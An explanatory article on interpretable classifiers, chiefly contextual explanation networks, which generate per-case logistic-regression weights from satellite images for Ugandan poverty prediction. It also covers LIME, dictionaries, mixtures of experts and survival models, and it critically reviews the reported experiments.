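# Context encoders and human-understandable concepts in neural classifiers

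## Readable attributes, context and concepts: the terms and the problem

A context encoder is a neural network that reads complicated data, such as a photograph or a patient's history, and outputs the weights of a small classifier. That classifier makes a prediction from a second set of inputs that a person can read, such as survey answers or laboratory results. A related family of models uses only the raw data. In these models, a network predicts human-named properties from the data, and a simple classifier uses those properties to make the final prediction. Both approaches belong to interpretable machine learning, the study of models whose predictions people can inspect and question.

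*Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) motivated the first design with a task from Uganda, in which a model predicts whether households in a place are poor from satellite images of the place and the households' survey answers. The data come from a living standards survey that the Uganda Bureau of Statistics ran in 2011 and 2012. *Transfer Learning from Deep Features for Remote Sensing and Poverty Mapping* (Xie, Jean and colleagues, 2015) had already turned the survey data into a classification problem. The survey covers 2,716 households in 643 clusters, each a village in the countryside or a neighbourhood in a town. Each household is labelled poor or not poor based on its spending, and each cluster takes the label of the majority of its households. Xie and colleagues used about 100 image tiles for each cluster, each a kilometre on a side, around the cluster's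 average location.

Suppose the model returns "poor", and an official who distributes aid asks why. A common type of explanation for image models scores every pixel by its influence on the answer. A hundred tiles of 400 by 400 pixels contain 16 million pixels. Even with a clean map of the most influential ones, the official would have to guess what the network responded to, such as a roof, its shadow or the colour of the soil. To protect privacy, the surveyors also shifted each published location by up to five kilometres in each direction and withheld the positions of individual homes, so a highlighted patch may well show land where none of the surveyed households lives.

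The survey answers are a better vocabulary. Al-Shedivat and colleagues used 65 of them, including the reliability of the water source and the proportion of houses with walls of unburnt brick. "Poor, mainly because the water supply is unreliable" is something an official can check on a visit, or dispute. Ayush, Uzkent and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Interpretable Poverty Maps using Object Detection in Satellite Images*, count unreadable image features among the two main obstacles to the use of such methods by policymakers. (The other is that the methods did badly at predicting consumption, on which official poverty figures rest.)

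Readability depends on the reader. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow for a cyclist. An engineer investigating the failure needs a detailed record of the car's processing, but that record would overwhelm the driver, who needs to know only that the car has not recognised the cyclist.

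### Classifiers, weights and encoders

A classifier is a rule that assigns each case to one of several classes. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, is among the simplest. It multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. An attribute here is a readable variable that somebody supplies to the model. With x for the list of attributes, w for their weights and b for the constant:

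P(y = poor | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Suppose the first attribute is 1 where the water source is unreliable and 0 elsewhere, with a weight of 1.2. The second is the share of houses with unburnt-brick walls, with a weight of 0.8, and b is −1. A cluster with unreliable water and half its houses in unburnt brick scores 1.2 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.6, which gives a probability of "poor" of about 65 per cent. Water contributed three times as much to the score as walls. The water weight also means that a change from reliable to unreliable water multiplies the odds of "poor" by exp(1.2), or about 3.3, if the share of unburnt-brick walls stays the same.

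For more than two classes the model computes one score per class, exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum:

P(y = i | x) = exp((Wx + b)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp((Wx + b)ⱼ)

W now holds one row of weights for each class and b one constant for each; θ stands for W and b together.

Any such weights describe the classifier, so a large weight on water explains the prediction "poor" but doesn't show that a new well would make anyone richer. There also have to be few of them for the model to be easy to understand. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020), a review of the field, repeats Zachary Lipton's point that a linear model with a great many inputs is no easier to understand than a compact neural network, whereas a sparse linear model, in which most weights are zero, is easy to understand.

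The inputs also need names, which is a problem with images. A neural encoder is a network, or the front part of one, that turns raw data into a list of numbers for a later step to use. Xie and colleagues used an eight-layer image network to convert each tile into 4,096 numbers, averaged these over the tiles of a cluster, and passed the result to a logistic regression. The last step of their model therefore has the same formula as the example above, but nobody can read it because the 4,096 inputs have no names. Inside the network, the team found filters that responded mostly to roads or to farmland. Another seemed to group water, barren land and forest together, presumably because all three are dark at night and the team had trained the network on night-time brightness. Networks sometimes learn human categories, but their training doesn't guarantee it.

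One remedy is to make the network predict named quantities. A concept is a property with a human-understandable name that the model itself represents between the input and the class. Ayush and colleagues ran an object detector over satellite images of Uganda, counted the buildings, trucks, boats and other objects it found, and predicted household spending from the counts. A truck count is as easy to read as a survey answer, but it can be wrong because the detector missed trucks rather than because a household misreported. On ten Ugandan images that the team labelled by hand, the detector's average recall (roughly, the share of objects present that it found) was about 50 per cent for buildings and 45 per cent for trucks.

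### Context encoders and concept encoders

A context encoder and a concept encoder may take the same image as input, but they produce different outputs. A context encoder takes the context, written c, and outputs θ, the weights that a classifier will apply to the attributes. A concept encoder takes the raw input, written u, and outputs z, the values of the concepts. For a Ugandan cluster, the context encoder sets how much an unreliable water source should count in a place that looks like this one, so it can give a town different weights from a farming district. The concept encoder estimates facts about the place, such as how many buildings stand there. A model that predicts with generated weights is a contextual explanation network, and one that predicts concepts first and then the class from the concepts alone is a concept bottleneck model.

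| Symbol | Meaning | In the Ugandan case |
|---|---|---|
| c | context, the complex input that a context encoder reads | satellite images |
| x | attributes, supplied as a separate input | survey answers |
| θ | generated weights, the context encoder's output | how much each answer counts in this place |
| u | raw input that a concept encoder reads | satellite images |
| z | predicted concepts, the concept encoder's output | counts of buildings or trucks |
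| y | the class | poor or not poor |

The papers use conflicting notation. Ayush and colleagues, for example, write x for the images and c for map coordinates. The papers also use the same terms for different things. Beaudouin and colleagues use "context" to mean the audience for an explanation, the setting and the law, none of which is an input to the network. In *Context Encoders*, Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016) use "context encoder" for an unrelated network that fills in a missing region of an image from its surroundings.

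### What "auxiliary" can mean

The survey answers in the Ugandan task are an auxiliary input, which the model uses alongside the main input, the images, each time it makes a prediction. It cannot make predictions without them. "Auxiliary" can also describe data that a model uses only during training, such as the night-time lights in the work of Xie and colleagues, which the trained model does not need to make predictions.

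A few hundred labelled clusters are too few to train a large image network. Xie and colleagues therefore trained theirs to predict how bright a place is at night from its daytime image, a task for which they had over 330,000 examples. Because brightness served as a label, the trained model could assess a new village from daytime images alone. For comparison, the team also built a classifier that took brightness as its input and so needed it for every new case. This classifier labelled nearly every unlit cluster poor, although only 51 per cent were. The image model classified 52 per cent of them as poor. The near match in totals does not prove that it picked the right ones, but it was clearly using something in the images besides darkness.

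A network can also predict an auxiliary output alongside the class. For example, a model that predicts poverty might have a second output for roof material. Training on both tasks may improve the layers they share. However, the poverty prediction does not depend on the roof output, so changing that output from "thatch" to "iron" would leave the poverty prediction unchanged. The roof output therefore does not explain the poverty prediction, even if it looks sensible beside it. In a bottleneck model, by contrast, the class prediction depends on the concepts.

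### Explaining a trained model after the fact

Marcinkevičs and Vogt follow the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in distinguishing models that people can understand directly from post hoc explanations of models that they cannot. A post hoc explanation is computed after training and plays no part in the prediction. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Al-Shedivat and colleagues compare with their own. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to work on any classifier f, provided one can give f inputs and observe its outputs. For a single image c, LIME works as follows.

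1. Divide the image into super-pixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels. The readable description x is a list of ones, one for each patch present. (For a text, the patches are words.)
2. Grey out a random selection of patches. This gives a new list x′, with zeros for the missing patches, and a matching altered image c′. Run the classifier on c′ and record f(c′). Repeat many times.
3. Give each altered image a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original: π(c′) = exp(−D(c, c′)² / σ²), where σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is.
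4. Fit a linear model g(x′) = w·x′ to the recorded outputs, counting near samples more than far ones and allowing at most K non-zero weights.

The fourth step looks for the model g that minimises

Σ π(c′) · (f(c′) − g(x′))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over all the samples. In words, g should reproduce the classifier's outputs close to the case at hand, and it should be simple. Ω(g) is the penalty on complexity; Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any model with more than K weights. An exact solution would take too long, so they first pick K patches with the lasso, a form of regression that drives most weights to zero, and then fit the weights of those K by least squares.

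Explaining a classifier's predictions can reveal faults that its accuracy hides. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a text classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. The classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

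LIME has limits that its designers acknowledge. If a model calls sepia-toned pictures "retro", no selection of image patches can express the reason. If the classifier is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no linear model will fit it there. In 2016, an explanation took under three seconds on a laptop for a large random forest and about ten minutes for the Inception image network. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to sampling noise because distant samples carry little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) reports sources of uncertainty in the fitting that users should not overlook.

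The Ugandan case raises another difficulty for LIME, which builds its readable parts from the input itself and needs an altered input for every altered description. LIME can grey out patches of a satellite image, but no part of the image represents a reliable water source, and changing the survey answer about water does not produce a new image for the classifier.

These problems concern faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computed. Marcinkevičs and Vogt call an explanation unfaithful when it does not reflect the model's inner workings. Ribeiro and colleagues set a weaker requirement, local fidelity, which means that the explanation must match how the model behaves near the case being explained. Two different computations can produce similar outputs in a small neighbourhood, so a close fit there is evidence about the model's outputs but does not establish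 how the model computes them.

The weights from a context encoder are local, since each case gets its own, but they are not post hoc. Beaudouin and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms. The classifier multiplies the attributes by these weights to reach its answer, so for that last step the explanation and the computation are the same. How the encoder gets from the image to the weights is as opaque as in any other network, as Al-Shedivat and colleagues concede.

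## How a context encoder builds a classifier for each case

For the Ugandan households, Al-Shedivat and colleagues built a contextual explanation network that makes each prediction in four steps.

1. An image network trained on night-time brightness converts the satellite images of a cluster into 4,096 numbers, as in the work of Xie and colleagues. With only 500 training examples, the team left this network unchanged to avoid overfitting (fitting accidents of the training data).
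2. A small trainable network converts the 4,096 numbers into 16 attention values, none of them negative, which add up to 1.
3. The model stores 16 weight vectors, the same for every cluster. It multiplies each vector by its attention value and adds up the results. The sum is θ, which holds one weight for each of the 65 survey attributes and a constant.
4. The model uses θ in a logistic regression on the survey answers, which gives the probability of "poor".

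The images affect the predicted probability only through the weights θ, and the survey answers enter only at the last step. An official who has θ and the survey answers can therefore redo that step by hand. The official can also change an answer about water and recompute the probability with the same weights, because the images haven't changed.

Nearly all of the complexity is in the encoder. It has about half a million trainable parameters, whereas 16 vectors of 66 numbers contain only 1,056 numbers in total.

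### The general formula

The four steps are a special case of a broader definition. A contextual explanation network is any model of the form

P(y | x, c) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | c) dθ

Here P(y | x, θ) is the prediction of a simple classifier with weights θ, and P(θ | c) is the probability the encoder assigns to those weights in context c. The integral averages the predictions of all possible classifiers in proportion to their probabilities. In this general form, the prediction can take account of both the urban and the rural weights when a satellite image doesn't make clear which apply.

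The explanation of a prediction ŷ is then a distribution too:

P(θ | ŷ, x, c) ∝ P(ŷ | x, θ) P(θ | c)

Classifiers that were likely in this context and that favour the predicted class get the most probability.

An integral over 66 dimensions would be expensive to compute for every case. A deterministic encoder avoids it by giving all the probability to a single θ, which it computes as a function φ of the context. In mathematical terms P(θ | c) becomes a delta function, a spike at φ(c) with nothing anywhere else, and the integral reduces to

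P(y | x, c) = P(y | x, θ = φ(c))

The prediction now takes one forward pass, a single run from the inputs to the output. The distribution over explanations shrinks to the same point φ(c), so the explanation needs no further computation.

With a deterministic encoder and a linear classifier, the network can use very different weights in different contexts, but within each context it is limited to a linear function of the attributes. Suppose that in one kind of place, the poor clusters are those with exactly one of two attributes. No linear classifier of the two attributes can reproduce this pattern. If the encoder produces nearly the same weights for the images of all the clusters there, the whole network fails too, however large the encoder is.

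### Unconstrained weights and dictionaries

The simplest encoder outputs all the weights directly. Its last layer has one output for each number in θ, and nothing restricts the values. Al-Shedivat and colleagues give two reasons to restrict them. An unrestricted encoder may produce unstable weights that overfit. It may also produce 500 unrelated classifiers for 500 clusters, so a reader who wants to know how the model treats towns in general would have to compare them one by one.

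Their remedy is the dictionary from the Ugandan example. It contains K weight vectors, or atoms, and the encoder chooses only the proportions in which to mix them:

θ = Σₖ αₖ(c) θₖ, with every αₖ(c) ≥ 0 and Σₖ αₖ(c) = 1

Each atom θₖ is a complete classifier, with weights for all the attributes and all the classes. The network usually computes the attention values αₖ(c) by exponentiating K raw scores and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The atoms do not depend on the context, so a person can inspect the whole dictionary before looking at any case.

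For example, an earlier version of the paper includes a dictionary of atoms for film reviews. The context is the text of a review, the attributes are the proportions of 50 topics in that text, and the model predicts whether the reviewer liked the film. Atom 5 gives a weight of 0.3 to a topic with the words "kid", "child", "disney" and "family", and −0.2 to a topic about sex and violence. Atom 11 gives −0.2 to the family topic and 0.2 to the sex and violence topic. Al-Shedivat and colleagues interpret the two atoms as different standards for judging films, one of which suits family films. An equal mix of the two atoms would give the family topic a weight of 0.05 and the other topic a weight of zero.

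Because the attention values are proportions, a generated weight always lies within the range of the atoms' weights. If the atoms' weights for unreliable water run from −0.5 to 2, no satellite image can produce a weight of 10. This rules out the classifiers with extreme weights that an unconstrained encoder might generate.

The dictionary does less to keep the classifier sparse. A mixture can have a non-zero weight wherever any of its atoms has one, so ten atoms with five non-zero weights each could produce a classifier with fifty. The generated classifier is as sparse as its atoms only if the attention concentrates on one or two of them, or if the atoms use the same attributes.

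### Mixing weights and mixing predictions

A third encoder keeps the dictionary but uses it differently. It treats each atom as a separate classifier, an "expert", lets every expert make its own prediction, and averages the predictions:

P(y | x, c) = Σₖ P(k | c) P(y | x, θₖ)

This is a mixture of experts. In the general formula, P(θ | c) now puts all its probability on the K atoms, and the attention values are the probabilities of each atom. The model averages the atoms' predictions, whereas the dictionary encoder combines their weights into a single classifier.

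In an invented example, a case has one attribute with the value x = 1, the dictionary has two atoms with weights 4 and −1, and the classifier has no constant term. With attention 0.8 on the first atom and 0.2 on the second, the dictionary encoder generates the weight 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.0. Since x = 1, the score is also 3.0, which the logistic formula converts to a probability of 0.95. Reversing the attention gives the same case a weight of 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0 and a probability of 0.5.

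The mixture of experts starts from the experts' own probabilities, which are 0.98 for a score of 4 and 0.27 for a score of −1.

| Attention on the two atoms | Generated weight | Probability from mixed weights | Probability from mixed predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The gap between 0.95 and 0.84 arises because the logistic curve flattens near 1. In the mixture of experts, the confident expert can contribute at most 0.8, its share of the attention, because no probability exceeds 1. Raising its weight from 4 to 40 increases the mixture's probability only to 0.85. The dictionary encoder averages the weights before applying the logistic function, so the same change would raise its score to 31.8 and its probability to almost 1. An atom with large weights can therefore dominate the dictionary encoder's prediction even when other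 atoms also receive attention, while in the mixture each expert's prediction always counts in proportion to its attention.

Mixing weights has a clear advantage for explanation because a single classifier makes the prediction. No single weight describes the mixture of experts. At x = 1, a weight of about 1.65 would give the mixture's probability, 0.84. If the attribute can also take the value 2, that weight predicts 0.96 there, whereas the mixture gives 0.82. As the attribute increases, the mixture's probability rises and then falls, which logistic regression with a fixed weight cannot reproduce.

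The mixture instead ranks the experts. If the model in the example predicts class 1, the formula for the distribution over explanations gives the first expert 0.8 × 0.98 / 0.84, or about 94 per cent of the responsibility, and the second expert the other 6 per cent. A reader then gets two short classifiers and their shares. This kind of explanation may be usable with two experts but much less so with sixteen.

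Smoother distributions over θ are also possible. Al-Shedivat and colleagues mention variational autoencoding, which trains a network to output a distribution instead of a single point, but leave it for later work. Their main experiments use deterministic encoders, with mixtures of experts for comparison.

### Training without correct explanations

Nobody tells the network what the right weights are. The training data consist of contexts, attributes and classes, and training adjusts the encoder and the atoms together so that the generated classifiers give high probability to the correct classes. The quantity to minimise is the average negative log likelihood over N examples:

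L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ = φ(cᵢ))

The formula in the paper is missing its minus sign, but the surrounding text makes clear that one was intended. A prediction of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05 if it is right. If it is wrong, the model has given the correct class a probability of only 0.05, and the loss is about 3.0.

Gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, works out how a small change in each adjustable number would affect the loss, and moves each one a little in the direction that lowers it. For a model with two classes that predicts probability p when the true label is y, the gradients for a single example are

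- for atom k: αₖ (p − y) x
- for the raw attention score of atom k: αₖ (p − y)(θₖ·x − θ·x)

Suppose the case with attention 0.8 and 0.2 belongs to class 0, so the prediction of 0.95 was badly wrong. The atoms' gradients are 0.76 and 0.19. Training therefore lowers both weights, the first by about four times as much because it had four times the attention. The gradients for the raw attention scores are 0.76 and −0.76, so attention moves from the atom with weight 4 to the one with weight −1. These score gradients also pass into the encoder and change its internal settings so that similar contexts will get a similar shift in attention.

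One mistake can thus change both the dictionary, which every case shares, and how the encoder assigns cases to atoms. Training makes both changes only to improve the accuracy of the final prediction. Nothing in L rewards weights that make sense to a person, and a network could even put the class information into θ and make little use of the attributes. Al-Shedivat and colleagues therefore add an entropy penalty in some experiments.

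### Sparsity penalties

Readability needs its own terms in the objective. For a dictionary the full objective can be written as

L + λ₁ Σₖ ‖θₖ‖₁ + λ₂ Σₖ ‖θₖ‖₂²

The L1 norm ‖θₖ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of an atom's weights, and ‖θₖ‖₂² is the sum of their squares. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty. The L2 penalty pulls each weight toward zero in proportion to its size, so it restrains large weights and hardly affects small ones. The L1 penalty pulls every weight toward zero with the same force, λ₁. If moving an attribute's weight away from zero would improve the fit at a rate below λ₁, the weight ends up at or very near zero. An unconstrained encoder has no atoms, so the penalties apply to the weights it generates.

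The earlier version of the paper lists the settings that worked best. Al-Shedivat and colleagues chose quite different values for different data:

| Context | Attributes | Atoms | λ₁ | λ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of Uganda | survey answers | 16 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Film reviews | topics | 16 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Film reviews | individual words | 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Images of handwritten digits | 400 coarse pixels | 64 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
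| Records of hospital patients | clinical measurements | 16 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |

The L1 penalty for the film topics is a thousand times weaker than the one for Uganda, and it leaves many weights non-zero. In the printed dictionary, atom 5 has non-zero weights for 34 of the 50 topics, even after the team set very small values to zero to make the chart clearer. That is hardly sparse enough to make a linear model easy to understand. A reader can pick out the family and violence topics, but 32 other weights also affect the score.

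### How many atoms

The size of the dictionary controls how far the classifier can vary from case to case. The attention values must add up to 1, so if the dictionary has only one atom, that atom always gets a value of 1. Every case then gets the same weights, and the network is an ordinary linear model whatever the context contains. Al-Shedivat and colleagues note that this model does somewhat worse than standard logistic regression, because they train it with the randomised methods used for neural networks.

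With two atoms, the weights can lie anywhere on the straight line between two classifiers. With three, they can lie anywhere in a triangle, and so on. In the example with weights 4 and −1, the weight can take any value in between. Two atoms are much more restrictive with 65 attributes, because all the weights have to move together. If one atom is a sensible classifier for towns and the other for farming districts, a fishing village can only get a blend of the two.

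Experiments on film reviews and handwritten digits tested dictionary sizes from 1 to 512. The models did markedly worse when the dictionary was below a critical size, and large dictionaries made them as flexible as a deep network. The right size depends on the data and the attributes, so it has to be found by trying several sizes on examples held back from training.

According to the paper, a dictionary that is too large is less of a problem, because a small sparsity penalty makes the model use a few atoms and shrink the others to zero. An atom of zeros still reduces the generated weights when it receives attention, which moves the prediction towards even odds. For example, if half the attention falls on it and half on an atom with weight 4, the generated weight is 2. Counting the non-zero atoms is therefore a slightly misleading way to judge how many distinct classifiers the encoder can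 produce.

### Varying coefficients and mixtures of experts

Statisticians had let regression weights depend on other variables long before deep learning. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced varying-coefficient models in 1993, in order to make linear regression more flexible. In these models the score has the form

β₁(r₁) x₁ + β₂(r₂) x₂ + …

Each coefficient β is a smooth function of another variable r, called an effect modifier. For example, the weight of blood pressure in a risk score might change gradually with age. Al-Shedivat and colleagues report that the original work focused on coefficients that change over time and on cases where each coefficient has its own modifier. It estimated the functions β without assuming a particular formula.

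Al-Shedivat and colleagues claim to extend the varying-coefficient model in three ways: the modifier can be as complicated as an image, a deep network computes the coefficients, and the coefficients can be random. A deterministic encoder doesn't use the third extension, so the network that predicts poverty in Uganda is essentially a varying-coefficient model whose modifier is a satellite image and whose coefficients are constrained by a dictionary. The idea is therefore less novel than its name suggests, but statisticians have decades of practice with the basic reading of the weights. Nobody in 1993 could have estimated a smooth function of 4,096 image features from a few hundred villages. The pre-trained image network makes that feasible.

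Mixtures of experts are slightly older. Robert Jacobs and colleagues proposed them in 1991 as a way to divide a problem among several models. The gate, which sets each expert's share, received the same input as the experts. Readability was not an aim, so both gate and experts could be as complex as the designer liked. Expectation maximisation, a common way to train such a mixture, alternates between two steps. The first calculates each expert's responsibility for each example, as in the 94 and 6 per cent above but with the true class in place of the predicted one. The second refits every expert, weighting each example by that responsibility.

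Jiang and Tanner showed in 1999 that mixtures of simple regression models can approximate any smooth distribution as the number of components grows. Al-Shedivat and colleagues take this as a sign that simple explanations need not limit a contextual explanation network's accuracy. They caution that practical encoders are more restricted than the theory allows, and that the classical mixtures do not split the input into context and attributes. The split is deliberate, since it forces the explanation into terms that somebody chose in advance, but it also makes the model depend on that choice. If the survey left out everything that matters for poverty, for example, no choice of weights would make its answers useful.

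Networks that generate the parameters of other networks use a more similar technique. By 2016 several groups had used them to handle new classes from a few examples or none. In that work, the generated network is usually as hard to interpret as the one that generates it. Al-Shedivat and colleagues instead restrict the output to a type of model that a specialist in the field can interpret.

### Explanations for a sequence of outcomes

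Some tasks require several connected outputs, such as predicting how a patient's risk of death changes from week to week. For these tasks, Al-Shedivat and colleagues replace the linear classifier with a conditional random field, which scores every possible combination of outputs and converts the scores into probabilities. Each score is made up of terms that involve only a few of the outputs, and the encoder generates the weights in those terms.

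Their survival model follows a design that Yu and colleagues published in 2011. It divides time into m intervals and uses one output for each, y¹ to yᵐ, which is 0 while the patient is alive and 1 from the interval of death onwards. Because death is permanent, the model gives zero probability to any sequence in which a 0 follows a 1. That leaves m + 1 possible sequences, which for three intervals are 111, 011, 001 and 000.

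Every interval t has its own weights θᵗ. Leaving aside the learned terms for steps between neighbouring intervals, the score of a sequence is the sum of x·θᵗ over all the intervals in which it has a 1. For a patient who survives exactly k intervals this gives

P(survives exactly k intervals | x) = exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ), where Sₖ = Σₜ₌ₖ₊₁ᵐ x·θᵗ

The sum over j runs from 0 to m, and Sₘ is 0. Suppose that a patient's attributes and weights give x·θᵗ the values −1, 0.5 and 1 in the three intervals:

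| Sequence | Meaning | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | dies in the first interval | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 011 | dies in the second | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| 001 | dies in the third | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| 000 | survives all three | 0 | 0.10 |

Patients whose outcome is only partly known are common in medical data. Someone may leave a study alive after the first interval and never return. The model handles this by adding up the sequences that are still possible, here the last three, which gives 0.83. Training maximises the product of such probabilities over all patients. (The paper prints a sum in place of the product, another slip.)

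The encoder generates the weights with a recurrent network, which processes the context one interval at a time and carries a summary from each interval to the next. At each interval, the network outputs new attention values over one shared dictionary. Two penalties come from Yu and colleagues. One keeps the weights small, and the other discourages differences between θᵗ and θᵗ⁺¹, so that an attribute's influence does not change sharply from week to week unless the data support the change.

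The result is a curve for each attribute that shows how its weight changes over time. For one patient, the weight of a cancer diagnosis might be small at first and rise over the following months. This explanation is more detailed than a single list of weights, but also much longer. One of the data sets covers three years in 156 weekly intervals and uses 50 variables, so the full explanation for one patient contains at least 7,800 weights. Al-Shedivat and colleagues plot only the most influential attributes, so the reader has to trust that the rest matter little.

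### What the structure rules out

Conditional random fields are simple because they leave out direct connections between some of the outputs. In a chain, each output is linked only to its neighbours. Given the attributes and weights, once the state in week 2 is known, the state in week 1 provides no further information about week 3. Al-Shedivat and colleagues prove in their first proposition that an encoder cannot make up for a missing link if P(θ | c) treats the components of θ as independent of one another. The network as a whole then has exactly the same independencies as the explanation class.

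A deterministic encoder gives each case a single θ, so the network's distribution over outputs is the distribution of one chain. For example, if an illness's flare-ups tend to return after two weeks regardless of what happens in between, a chain cannot express that tendency for a given patient, and a better image or text encoder would not help. The designer would have to add a link between weeks 1 and 3, which would make the explanation more complicated.

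The restriction does not limit the distributions that the survival model can represent for any one patient. A patient who is alive in week 2 was also alive in week 1, so the earlier week adds no further information. A chain can therefore represent every possible distribution over that patient's time of death. The proposition also has no consequences for a single output such as "poor", because there are no links to leave out.

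Mixtures of experts do not meet the condition, although the paper says they do. A counterexample has two outputs with no link between them and two experts with equal shares. The first expert gives each output a 90 per cent chance of being 1, and the second gives each a 10 per cent chance. The weights are not independent, because knowing the weight for one output identifies the expert and therefore the other weight. The outputs are dependent as well. The second output initially has a 50 per cent chance of being 1, but if the first output turns out to be 1, the first expert is probably the right one, and the chance for the second output rises to 82 per cent. Averaging predictions can therefore represent connections that no single expert contains, so a reader who inspects the experts one at a time will not find them.

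## What the first experiments measured

Al-Shedivat and colleagues tested contextual explanation networks on the Ugandan clusters, film reviews, two image datasets and hospital patient records. *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2018), a workshop paper, reported early results. Other results appeared in preprints, and Al-Shedivat and colleagues published the final version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2020. Some figures changed between versions, so those below come from the journal version unless another is named. Nearly all the experiments measured accuracy, and none involved people using the explanations.

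### Poverty in Uganda

Al-Shedivat and colleagues trained their models on 500 clusters and tested them on 142. Every model that used the images started from the same 4,096 image features.

| Model | Inputs | Accuracy (%) | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | images | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| Logistic regression | 65 attributes | 75.7 | 82.2 |
| Multilayer perceptron | both | 77.4 | 78.7 |
| Mixture of 16 experts | both | 77.9 | 85.4 |
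| Contextual explanation network, 16 atoms | both | 81.5 | 84.2 |

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen poor cluster a higher score than a randomly chosen cluster that is not poor.

The attributes predict poverty much better than the images do. Adding the images through a context encoder raises accuracy from 75.7 to 81.5 per cent, or about eight more correct clusters out of 142. The team concludes that different linear models suit different contexts. However, the constant in θ also varies with the images, so the images could raise or lower the probability of "poor" without changing how much any attribute counts. The multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer, also received both the attributes and the images, but it is a weak baseline. It had over 4,000 inputs and only 500 training examples, and its AUC was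 lower than that of logistic regression on the attributes alone.

The mixture of experts is the closest comparison to the contextual explanation network, because it has the same architecture and differs only in mixing predictions instead of weights. The contextual explanation network's accuracy is 3.6 points higher, or about five clusters out of 142. At an accuracy near 80 per cent, the standard error (the typical variation from one random sample of clusters to another) is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 142), or about 3.4 points. The lead is therefore about one standard error of a single accuracy figure, and the mixture has the higher AUC. These results don't establish that mixing weights works better than mixing predictions.

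It is also unclear how many clusters the figures cover. An appendix describes five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each in turn. A single test on 142 clusters could not have produced 81.5 per cent, since 115 correct clusters would be 81.0 per cent and 116 would be 81.7. If the figures cover all 642 clusters, the lead is about 23 clusters and the standard error falls to 1.6 points. The lead would then be harder to dismiss. A proper test, though, would need the number of clusters on which the two models disagreed, which the team did not publish.

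### The urban and rural weights

For almost every cluster, the encoder put its attention on one of just two atoms, which the team calls M1 and M2. In the workshop paper, Al-Shedivat and colleagues used 32 atoms instead of 16 and again ended up with two. The encoder selects M1 more often for towns, especially around the major cities, and M2 more often for the countryside. The shares in the team's chart lie roughly between 30 and 70 per cent, so many towns and villages get the other atom.

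| Attribute | M1 (more often urban) | M2 (more often rural) |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable water | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Water from a public tap | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Walls of unburnt brick | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Thatched roof | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Electricity | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Brightness at night | −0.7 | −0.7 |

Thatched roofs have positive weights and electricity has negative ones, so positive weights presumably count towards "poor". Some of the differences make sense. For example, electricity is a stronger sign of wealth in the countryside, where fewer people have it. The weights for unreliable water are more puzzling, because they point towards poverty under M1 but slightly away from it under M2.

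The wording of the survey may be part of the reason. Other attributes in the list, such as "Long queues", "Far away" and "Contribution", look like answers to a question about why a household avoids a water source. If so, "unreliable" describes a source that the household could use but doesn't, and an official would need the questionnaire to interpret the weight correctly.

The two vectors are also far from sparse. Al-Shedivat and colleagues print 64 weights for each, rounded to one decimal place, and 58 are non-zero in M1 and 60 in M2. An official can still study two lists of this length. The team also used entropy to estimate that knowing which vector the encoder selected leaves most of the uncertainty about poverty unresolved.

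Since the model amounts to two logistic regressions and a switch between them, a simpler model might perform as well. The 65 attributes already include a marker for urban areas and nighttime brightness, so one could fit separate logistic regressions for urban and rural areas without any images. The team's comparisons don't include this model, so they don't show whether the satellite images were needed.

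The network also needs survey answers, and an agency that has sent people out to ask about roofs and water could ask about spending as well. Models that use only images do not need these answers, but they lose the survey's terms, such as roofs and water, for explaining predictions. Sarmadi, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Explaining Satellite Based Poverty Predictions with Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied a network that ranked places by wealth from satellite images better than people did, even though the people had sharper images. Their explanations refer to pixel colours and object sizes.

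### Film reviews

The film reviews come from IMDB, with 25,000 labelled reviews for training and validation and another 25,000 for testing. The encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions. The team tried two sets of attributes: the words in the review, and the topics a separately trained topic model finds in it.

The error rates differ from version to version:

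| Version | Error with words (%) | Error with topics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop paper | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Preprint | 5.92 | 6.25 |
| Journal | 6.52 | 6.24 |

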